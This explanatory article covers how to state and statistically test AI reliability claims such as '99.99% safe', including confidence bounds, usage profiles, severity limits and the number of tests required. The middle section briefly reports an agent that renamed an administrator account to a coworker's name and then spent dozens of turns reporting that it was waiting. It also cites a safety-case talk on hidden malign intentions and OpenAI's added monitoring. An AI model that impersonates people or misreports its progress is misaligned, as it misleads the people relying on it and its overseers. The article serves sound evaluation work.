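# Claims that an AI system is safe in 99.99% of scenarios, and how to measure rare failures

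## What a figure such as 99.99% says

Developers and their customers often describe the safety of an AI system with a percentage, such as safe behavior in 99.9% or 99.99% of cases. Subtracting that percentage from 100% gives the *failure rate*, the probability that one use of the system, drawn at random from a stated kind of use, ends in a stated failure. A system that behaves safely 99.99% of the time has a failure rate of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

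For example, a company might claim that its AI agent, which answers customers' questions about orders and bills, succeeds in 99.99% of conversations. The agent can look up accounts, but it must not reveal one customer's data to another. If each conversation counts as one use and a leak of another customer's data counts as a failure, the claim allows a leak in 1 out of 10,000 conversations.

A figure such as 99.99% measures safety only if it counts harmful failures and leaves out answers that are merely rude or useless. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes reliability, which is doing the required job without failure, from safety, which is freedom from intolerable harm. Frequent harmless mistakes make a service unreliable without making it dangerous.

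A computer program can have a failure probability even though programs do not wear out and an ordinary program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives the usual explanation: a software fault always causes a failure in the right circumstances, but those circumstances arise by chance. Almost any input will trigger some faults, while others need a very unusual combination of circumstances. Language models add a second source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a leak the next.

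Most of the agent's conversations are about late parcels, and nothing goes wrong in them. The leaks happen in the *tail*, the rare cases at the extreme of a distribution, which here are the uses where serious failures occur. For example, two customers might share a name and an address, and one of them might ask the agent to merge two accounts.

### Nines and scale

Engineers count reliability in *nines*: 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Each further nine divides the failure rate by ten. AI Safety Book's *Nines of Reliability* gives the number of nines for any probability of success p as k = −log₁₀(1 − p). By this formula, going from 99% to 99.9% gains a whole nine, while going from 62% to 63%, a slightly larger step in percentage points, gains 0.012 of a nine.

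What a given number of nines means in practice depends on how much people use the system.

| Success | Nines | Failure rate | Average failures at 1 million uses a day | Average failures at 10,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day | 100 a day |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day | 10 a day |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | 1 a day |
| 99.999% | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day | 1 every 10 days |
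| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 a day | 1 every 100 days |

At a million conversations a day, an agent that avoids leaking data in 99.99% of them still leaks somebody's data about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Raising the figure from 99.9% to 99.999% cuts failures a hundredfold, though the figure itself rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The same failure rate can reassure a customer and alarm the company, because the company has far more conversations. A customer who talks to the agent 20 times has about a 0.2% chance of a leak in at least one of those conversations. If conversations fail independently, a company with 10,000 conversations a day has about a 63% chance of at least one leak on any given day.

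Figures such as 99.99% can also describe availability, the share of time for which a service is running. O'Reilly's *Availability and reliability* distinguishes availability (0.999 means the service is running 99.9% of the time) from the share of inputs that the service gets wrong (2 failures per 1,000 inputs is a rate of 0.002). The agent could be available all year and still leak data every day.

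### Where numerical claims come from

Numerical reliability claims for software developed around machines that can kill people, especially aircraft and nuclear reactors. The best-known figure is the aviation requirement of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rushby traces it to the rule that no such failure should be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10 million hours in total. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, the hundred possible failures must together stay within about one per 10 million hours, so each is limited to about one per billion hours. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends measuring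 its probability of failure on demand. Random testing can demonstrate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, but nothing close to the aviation figure.

The aviation number comes from dividing the amount of harm people will tolerate by the total amount of use. A company that chooses 99.99% because it sounds high has skipped this calculation. If the company with the customer-service agent could accept one leak a year, at a million conversations a day, it would need a failure rate of 1 in 365 million, which is more than eight nines.

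Models now score close to 100% on many standard tests, so the scores no longer distinguish them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists two models with perfect scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with thirty problems. A model that gets 1 in 100 such problems wrong would still have about a 74% chance of a perfect score. Kim and colleagues measured failure rates directly, on a very large number of variants of simple school problems. On one problem, with each answer decided by a majority vote over 16 attempts, two small models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 0.0254% of the time and the other 0.0614%, about 2.4 times as often.

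The volume of use has also grown. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). In July 2025, when it had 700 million weekly users, people sent it 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. At that volume, a failure in 1 of every 10,000 messages would have happened about 257,000 times a day.

### The failure rate and the confidence in it

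Nobody can observe a failure rate directly. A tester runs a limited number of conversations, and the number of leaks that turn up depends partly on luck. A measured claim therefore needs two numbers, as in "we have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". The *confidence* describes how strongly the evidence supports that limit on the agent's failure rate.

The tester uses the results to compute an upper limit on the failure rate. The confidence level is how often this limit would be above the true rate if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times. At 95% confidence, the limit would be too low in no more than about one repetition in twenty. This does not mean that the agent is safe in 95% of conversations. More testing can justify more confidence without any change to the agent, and a repair can lower the failure rate before anyone has gathered the evidence to show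 it.

"We saw no failures" is a weaker statement than either of these, because it describes past tests without giving a failure rate or a confidence level. Suppose the company tried 1,000 conversations and found no leak. An agent that meets the claim, with 1 leak in 10,000 conversations, would produce that result about 90% of the time. An agent that leaks ten times as often would still produce it about 37% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the company has the better agent, and readers can't work out how weak unless the company says how many conversations it tried.

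Even a lot of good behaviour in ordinary use leaves rare failures mostly unexamined, and AI developers have met this problem in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff access to a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but did not think that anyone could rule out rare failures in which something in the context throws a model off.

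### Driving practice and the driving examination

How much a test result says about the failure rate also depends on how the testers chose their cases. Zhao compares the two main approaches to learning to drive. During practice, an instructor makes the learner repeat the difficult manoeuvres, because that is where the mistakes are and the point is to correct them. In the examination, an examiner follows a set procedure, under conditions meant to resemble ordinary driving, and decides whether the candidate is good enough. (Zhao concedes that examination routes are not a true statistical sample of everyday driving. The comparison is about purpose.)

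In *failure-seeking testing*, testers look for faults by choosing cases that are likely to fail. For the customer-service agent, they might spend a week posing as other people's spouses, mixing up account numbers and asking for "the other Maria's" invoice. Suppose they cause 40 leaks in 2,000 attempts. Each leak points to something the developers can repair, but the 2% is not the agent's failure rate, because real customers seldom behave like this. The percentage mostly reflects how hard the testers were trying.

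*Representative testing* estimates a failure rate by drawing cases from the usage profile, the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. Most test conversations will be uneventful, and testers may find one leak or none. They will learn little about what to fix, but the share of failures they see is a fair estimate of the share customers will see. A developer also needs failure-seeking tests, which look for problems to fix. Companies misuse test results when they use one kind of testing to support a claim that needs the other, for example by reporting an agent's score on a hard test suite as its reliability. Failure-seeking tests can support an estimate of the failure rate only if the testers know how much rarer their cases are in real use and correct for it.

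In Zhao's view, many public benchmarks are more like driving practice, because their tasks were chosen to be difficult and expose weaknesses. A benchmark score can still contribute to a reliability claim, but few headline scores come with everything this requires: a definition of failure, an argument that connects the test questions to actual use, and a statistical treatment of the uncertainty.

### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

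*Software Metrics Programs* (Fenton, 1999) explains why the number of faults found by failure-seeking testing is a poor measure of safety. A fault is a mistake in the software. A failure is an occasion when the software, in operation, does something other than what its users require. Every failure comes from some fault, but a fault may cause no failure for a very long time, until the software receives the inputs that trigger it.

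In the early 1980s, Edward Adams of IBM studied nine large software systems over many years of operation. The pattern was similar in all nine. About a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Faults that caused a failure at least once in five years made up less than 2% of the total.

Zhao calculates that removing a hundred faults that each appear once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A developer who announces a hundred fixes may therefore have improved the product less than one who fixed a single frequent fault.

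Fenton's figures support this. In one sample from a major system, a module that tied for the most faults found before release, with 65, had none afterwards. Another module had 15 before release and 35 after, the worst record in the sample. In a large telecommunications system, about 80% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. The number of faults found before release can depend on how thoroughly testers checked a module, as well as on how many faults it contained.

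Adams's pattern also explains why reliability gets harder to improve as it rises. Developers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so fixing one reduces the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

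Obscure faults can still do harm. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about twice a year among 10,000 machines, and a popular AI system gets far more use than that. Rare faults also add up. If the customer-service agent had a thousand separate faults, each causing a leak in 1 conversation out of 10 million, together they would reach the allowed rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester could run a million ordinary conversations and still miss most of the faults.

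## Write the claim so that it can be tested

"Safe in 99.99% of scenarios" can mean at least four different things:

- A use drawn at random from real use fails with probability 1 in 10,000.
- One prompt in 10,000 makes the system fail nearly every time, and all other prompts are safe.
- The developer listed 10,000 types of scenario, and the system handles 9,999 of them, however common each type is.
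- The system passed 99.99% of the runs in some test.

Suppose a few bad prompts cause all the leaks. If they make up 1 in 10,000 customer requests, the company will see about as many leaks as it would if 1 in 10,000 answers failed at random. But a customer who repeats a question after a random failure will almost certainly get a safe answer, while a customer who repeats a bad prompt will probably get the same leak again. If the company puts a bad prompt on a button in its app, customers may send it thousands of times a day.

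A pass rate describes only the test that produced it. A test with one failure in 10,000 runs could have used 10,000 different conversations, or ten conversations repeated 1,000 times each.

The claim is easiest to mistake for a failure rate when "scenarios" means types of scenario. Suppose the customer-service agent handles 9,999 types of request perfectly and always leaks data in the remaining one, where a customer asks about an order that someone else in the household placed. If 2% of conversations are of this type, only 98% of conversations are safe. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is 200 leaks a day, instead of the one there would be if 99.99% of conversations were safe. If the failing type came up only once in 10 million conversations, 99.99999% of conversations would be safe, although the agent would still handle the same 9,999 types out of 10,000.

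To turn a list of types into a failure rate, a tester needs two numbers for each type: its share of all uses, p, and the share of those uses that fail, f. The failure rate is then

p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

for K types. Engineers who test self-driving cars collect numbers of this kind. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) requires an estimate of exposure for every type of scenario, such as "once per hour" or "about 1% of driving time", and a probability for each specific version of the scenario within its type.

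Neither testing one type of scenario at a time nor testing on randomly drawn cases is always better, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which compares the two for self-driving cars. The better choice depends partly on whether a failure can occur in many types of scenario, as a misperception can, or only in one.

A list also leaves out whatever nobody thought of. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) discusses this objection to a well-known study of nuclear reactor accidents, and suggests adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability as for the rest. The company with the customer-service agent could do this fairly easily by counting the conversations that fit none of the types on its list.

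### Whose use the claim covers

The shares p₁ to p_K are a simple form of the usage profile. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) cites a 1993 article by J. D. Musa for the idea of measuring how a program's intended users use it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives a method for language-model agents. The assessor divides uses into non-overlapping kinds, each containing uses of about equal difficulty, and counts how often each kind appears in a log. If the log is short, exact shares would be hard to defend, so the assessor can use a range of plausible shares.

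For the customer-service agent, the kinds might include late parcels, disputed bills, changes of address and questions about shared accounts. The company needs especially good estimates for shared accounts, where it expects leaks.

Because the failure rate depends on these shares, Zhao argues that a model has no single reliability figure, only one for a particular group of users and a particular use. Two people can run the same program and have different failure rates because one sends inputs that trigger a fault more often. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure, since a polite refusal might satisfy one user and be useless to another.

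*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of how the same model's error rate can change with the mix of questions. In its evaluation, as Zhao reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions like the first set for every one like the second would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 41%. The researchers chose their mixes of questions for illustration and did not measure what real users ask. The effect can be larger for rare failures, where researchers have measured a hundredfold shift after changing only the distribution of prompts.

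The argument also applies within a single company. Suppose the agent leaks in 1 conversation out of 10,000, but every leak involves customers who share an address with another customer, and these customers account for 1% of conversations. The company's claim of 99.99% is true of its customers as a whole, but the figure for this group is only 99%. A company can make a separate claim for each group that it has reason to think is at higher risk, though not for every customer.

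### What counts as one use

A claim of 99.99% also needs a unit of use, such as a conversation or a message, because changing the unit can make the same system look better or worse. Suppose the agent sends eight messages in each conversation, and in 1 conversation out of 10,000, one of those messages contains a leak. Counted by message, the leak rate is 1 in 80,000, so the company could advertise 99.99875% without improving the system.

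The opposite mistake is to measure failures per step and read the result as a rate per task. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, a task of N steps contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

An agent that fails in 1 step out of 10,000 fails about 2% of 200-step tasks. To fail only 1 task in 10,000, it would have to fail in about 1 step out of 2 million.

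Steps are rarely independent. If failures are concentrated in a few tasks, fewer tasks fail overall. In the extreme case, each task goes wrong either at every step or at none, and only 1 task in 10,000 fails. If a tester knows only the failure rate per step, and each task has 200 steps, the share of tasks that fail could be anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, a 200-fold range.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give reasons to expect bunching. They had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent that has made an early mistake may therefore keep building on it. Because all the runs failed, they don't show how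 often agents notice an error and recover.

Step failures and task failures also differ because an agent can recover from some errors. An agent that sends a badly formed request to a database can try again and still complete the task. But the customer-service agent can't take back an address once a stranger has read it, and Wang and colleagues point out that an unauthorized disclosure is a safety failure whatever the final answer is.

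Measuring failures per action can make an agent look more reliable when it gets stuck. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. The failure rate per action was therefore about 2%, although the task failed.

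A conversation is a better unit for the customer-service agent, because customers care whether their data leaks at any point in it. The company must define when a conversation starts and ends. Zhao suggests that a billing conversation should start with a new request and end with an answer, a transfer to staff, the customer giving up, or a preset limit on its length. The company must also state in the claim how to score conversations that end in each of these ways. If it left out abandoned conversations, for example, it would miss any leak in which a customer saw someone else's invoice and closed the window.

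It also matters whether the agent remembers earlier conversations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of getting through a stated number of future tasks without a failure, and their method assumes each task starts in a fresh session. If the agent carries memory between conversations, one mistake can affect several of them, so the company can't treat them as independent.

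### What counts as a failure, and how bad it is

A tester needs a definition of a leak that two people would apply in the same way. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) has one that suits the running example. Its experiments added a second customer to the records available to customer-service agents. A leak was any message to the user containing a value, such as an email address or order number, that appeared in the second customer's profile or orders but not in the user's own records. When the second customer's record came first, the agents' original lookup tool led to leaks and to changes in the wrong account.

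This definition sensibly excludes information that both customers share, such as a street name. It also excludes hints, such as confirming that a neighbour has an account without repeating any value from the neighbour's records. A company that considers such a confirmation a breach of privacy would have to add it to the definition.

Even a precise definition leaves out severity, since a percentage counts a leaked order number and leaked card details as one failure each. Averaging the harm doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one has a weight of 1, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of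 tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters. They also report the frequency and severity of violations separately. When they tested 15 models on customer-service tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. They used only 26 tasks, which is far too few to measure how rare the severe ones are.

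Kaplan and Garrick objected to this kind of multiplication decades earlier, because it treats a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one as the same risk. They prefer to list what can happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. A curve drawn from this list shows the probability of damage at or above each level.

A developer can use the same idea to set limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, permits a lower probability for failures with worse consequences. A minor failure condition, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major condition, once in 10 million for a hazardous one, and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

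The company with the customer-service agent could set limits in the same hundredfold steps. The numbers here are only an illustration.

| Failure | Limit per conversation | Average at 10,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about the customer's own order, or worse | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| Any leak of another customer's data, or worse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| Leak of a home address or card details, or worse | 1 in 1 million | 1 every 100 days |
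| Leak of many customers' records at once | 1 in 100 million | 1 every 27 years |

Each row includes the more serious failures below it, so the company can't meet a limit by reclassifying a failure as more serious. Each row also needs its own evidence, because tests that support the limit for leaks in general may provide almost no evidence for the limit in the last row.

When a company sets a separate limit for each type of use, the failures allowed under each limit can add up. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a maximum rate, at each level of severity, for every type of scenario. A car that just met the limit in 1,000 types of scenario would have 1,000 times as many accidents in total as a single limit allows. The limits for the customer-service agent avoid this problem because they apply to all conversations together.

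### The claim in full

Written out, the company's claim about leaks might read as follows:

> The company has 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with release 12 of the agent contain a leak. Release 12 includes the model, instructions, account-lookup tool, identity check and output filter. A conversation starts with a customer's first message and ends when the customer leaves, when a member of staff takes over, or after 30 messages. Every conversation counts, however it ends. A leak is any message to the customer containing a value that is in another customer's records but not in the customer's own. The claim covers ordinary customers with the mix of requests the company recorded from September to November 2026. It expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company changes any part of the release or if the share of any listed kind of request doubles.

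The release includes the safeguards because they affect what customers see. If the output filter stops a leak before it reaches the customer, the conversation counts as safe. The same model without the filter would need a new claim. The words "ordinary customers" exclude attackers, who need separate treatment because they choose their requests to get around the safeguards.

The confidence level helps determine whether a system is accepted when the evidence is mixed. In an invented example from Zhao, a customer-support system is allowed serious failures in at most 2.5% of conversations, a limit 250 times looser than 1 in 10,000. The testers estimate a rate of 1.8%, but their upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so they can't accept the system, even though the true rate may well be below the limit.

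A company still has to make other decisions before it can test its claim. Zhao lists ten matters to settle, which for the customer-service agent come to these questions:

| Consideration | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Measure | Is the target a probability per conversation, a rate per hour or an average severity? |
| Unit of use | When does a conversation start and end? |
| Failure and severity | Which disclosures count as leaks, and how serious is each? |
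| Grader | Who or what decides whether a leak occurred, and how often is that decision wrong? |
| Failure process | Does the risk stay constant, or does it change during a conversation? |
| Dependence | Do some conversations share a customer, a technical fault or stored memory? |
| Usage profile | What do customers ask for, and how often? |
| Variation within a request | Does the risk depend on how a customer words the same request? |
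| Uncertainty | How much higher could the true rate be, given doubts about the profile and the grader as well as luck? |
| Version and lifetime | Which changes mean that the company must test again? |

A language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same request, whereas ordinary software can treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, by up to 76 percentage points. If the company tests only one wording of each request, it may miss the wording that causes the leak. To estimate the failure rate, it also needs to know how often customers use each wording.

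Zhao presents all this as a research agenda, and the parts have not yet been tested together. Researchers still need to show that a usage profile built this way predicts failures after release, and that confidence bounds remain valid when conversations depend on one another and use changes over time. Zhao also wrote mainly about language-model services. Assessing agents that take actions requires additional work, because the assessor must consider the tools, the permissions and any harm done along the way, even when the final answer looks correct.

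A company may lack some of the data it needs. It may have few records of its smallest customer groups, privacy rules may stop it from reading the relevant conversations, and customers may report only some of the leaks they see. Zhao would then have the company report a cautious upper limit or say that its evidence does not support the claim.

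## Work out how many tests the claim needs

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's leak rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 test conversations with no leaks. Running 10,000 without a leak gives only 63% confidence, because an agent that leaks at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still have about a 37% chance of passing that test.

### When no test fails

If each conversation leaks with probability p, independently of the others, n conversations all pass with probability

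(1 − p)ⁿ.

The company wants a clean result to be unlikely for any agent that breaks the claim. The hardest such agent to catch is one exactly at the limit, because an agent that leaks more often passes less often. So the company sets p to 0.0001 and looks for the smallest n that brings (1 − p)ⁿ down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,955.8.

It therefore needs 29,956 conversations without a leak. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the answer is 46,050.

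The same equation gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate after N tests with no failures. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives this bound as 1 − α^(1/N), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The paper also gives a simpler approximation, ln(1/α) ÷ N, which is always slightly higher and so never understates the bound. Because ln(1/0.05) is almost 3, the 95% bound is about 3 ÷ N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 1,000 conversations without a leak, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its leak rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That is 30 times the 1 in 10,000 that a 99.99% claim allows.

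| Claimed limit | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while adding a nine to the claimed safety rate, such as going from 99.99% to 99.999%, takes ten times as many. The number of tests doesn't depend on how much the system is used, so at 95% confidence a company with a million conversations a day needs the same 29,956 tests as one with 10,000.

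The arithmetic holds only if the tests are representative and independent of one another, and the testers have an adequate way to detect any failure. Bishop and Povyakalo take these conditions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. If the company runs 30,000 variations on a few hundred requests, it may have far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

### When some tests fail

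A leak during the test doesn't prove the claim false. An agent that leaks in 1 out of 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, still has a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 29,956 conversations.

The company can plan for this by allowing a few leaks in a longer test. The usual tool is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, named after the two statisticians who devised it. It is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would occur only 5% of the time. For k failures in n tests, the bound is the value of p that solves

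Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0 only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which is the rule for clean tests.

The table shows how a longer test benefits the company. In every row, an agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Leaks allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
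|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns show how often the test rejects a good agent. Statisticians call this the *producer's risk*, and the chance of accepting a bad system the *consumer's risk*. The confidence level limits only the consumer's risk. An agent with half the permitted leak rate fails the shortest test 78% of the time, or 90% of the time if the company asks for 99% confidence. To have a 95% chance of passing the shortest test, an agent could leak in only about 1 in 584,000 conversations, a rate 58 times lower than the claim allows. A company that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the limit should therefore choose one of the longer tests.

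The company must also choose the row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans on no leaks, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400 conversations, hoping to see no more. An agent whose true leak rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Sometimes a company needs an estimate of the failure rate itself, for example to compare two versions of its agent. This takes far more tests. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

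√((1 − p) ÷ (np)).

If the leak rate is 1 in 10,000, getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate takes about a million conversations, 33 times as many as the shortest test of the claim. The company would expect to see about 100 leaks in that many conversations. When failures are rare, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many turn up. With 100 failures the standard error is about 10%, with 25 it is about 20%, and with 4 it is about 50%. A company that finds two leaks in 63,000 conversations can say that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not much about how far below.

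### Trying again after a failed test

A company whose agent fails the test will usually fix the agent and test the new version. Suppose five successive versions are exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing the shortest test, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 14 versions, the chance is more than half. If the company announces only the successful test, readers will take it for much stronger evidence than it is.

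*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) points out that a system will eventually pass if its developers repeat the test often enough, whatever its true failure rate. A really bad system could need many attempts. For example, an agent that leaks at twice the permitted rate passes about once in 400. Systems near the limit are more likely to pass this way, and a company can guard against this by setting a stricter test in advance. If it allows itself five attempts and requires 46,050 clean conversations each time, the chance that at least one of five versions at the limit passes is 4.9%.

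Littlewood and Wright took up the problem because of real software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 tests in a row without a failure. If a test failed, the engineers would have to fix the fault and decide how many more tests to run. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and run another 4,603 tests. Its supporters thought this was cautious because it ignored the tests the software had passed before the failure.

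Littlewood and Wright showed that the proposal can be too lenient. An early failure is evidence that the developers' methods are poor or the problem is hard, and starting the count again ignores that evidence. Their alternative counts all the tests so far. It initially requires 4,602 tests, one fewer than the proposal, because they use a slightly different statistical method. If the software fails on test 1,000, it must then pass 5,635 more. If it fails on test 2,033, it must pass another 4,602, the same as at the start, and if it fails on the last test, it needs only 2,033 more.

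But a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Wright concede that their rules don't allow for this. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends counting only the tests passed since the last repair. A company can satisfy both arguments by running whichever test is longer. If the customer-service agent leaks in conversation 10,000, the company would need about 37,400 more clean conversations when counting everything so far, which is longer than a fresh test of 29,956. If it leaks in conversation 25,000, counting everything would leave only about 22,400, so the company should run the full fresh test.

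The repaired version also needs new test cases, since developers may have fixed only the cases they saw fail. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how engineers at EDF Energy, which runs nuclear power stations in Britain, tested a device that raises an alarm when strain changes too quickly. In more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, the device sometimes missed changes just beyond the alarm threshold, because an undocumented feature rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the settings and ran a new set of tests, all of which the device passed.

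### What a clean test predicts

A company may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about whether next month will pass without a leak, which a confidence bound doesn't predict. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99% confidence in a limit as if the true rate equaled the limit. The other 1% covers every higher rate, up to certain failure, and the bound doesn't show how much those rates add to the risk.

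Bayesian statistics can give a prediction. The tester begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the belief in each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of m more passes, (1 − p)ᵐ, over these beliefs gives

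(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so after 29,956 clean conversations there is only about an even chance that the next 29,956 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for running time. They found that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

According to the formula, the customer-service agent has a 75% chance of handling its next 10,000 conversations without a leak, and a 3% chance of handling the next million without one. A company can be 95% sure that no leak will occur only for the next 1,576 conversations, which is less than four hours at 10,000 conversations a day.

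Bayesian and ordinary statistics nearly agree on how strong the evidence is. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian test of the claim itself needs 29,955 clean conversations, one fewer than the ordinary test. The predictions look much worse because they concern a harder question, whether the system will get through a stated number of future uses without failing. Littlewood and Wright think this is the right question for safety-critical systems, and they prefer a rule that sets a target probability of no failures over those uses. Under that rule, the software always has to pass a longer test after a failure, however late the failure came.

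The uniform prior is the weak point, because it treats a leak rate between 50% and 60% as just as likely as one between 0% and 10%, which nobody would believe of an agent after months of development. A more favourable prior would improve the prediction, but the company would need separate evidence for it. Littlewood and Strigini show how heavily the conclusion can depend on the prior. If a tester can run only 1,000 hours of tests and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the tester must more or less believe that before testing starts.

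### One failure in a billion hours

Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as the aviation requirement of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer.

Two papers set out the problem in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

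| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion from the even-chance result. Someone with no other evidence who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run that long without failing.

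Both papers also examined whether developers could shorten testing by projecting a trend. A program fails less often as developers find and fix its faults, and a statistical model can estimate how far that decline will go. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs, assuming that the trend would continue perfectly. Developers would still have to find one last fault before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate, and finding that fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini added that the projection doesn't account for the chance that the latest repair made the program worse. Neither paper accepted the other popular shortcut, running several versions of a program and assuming that they fail independently.

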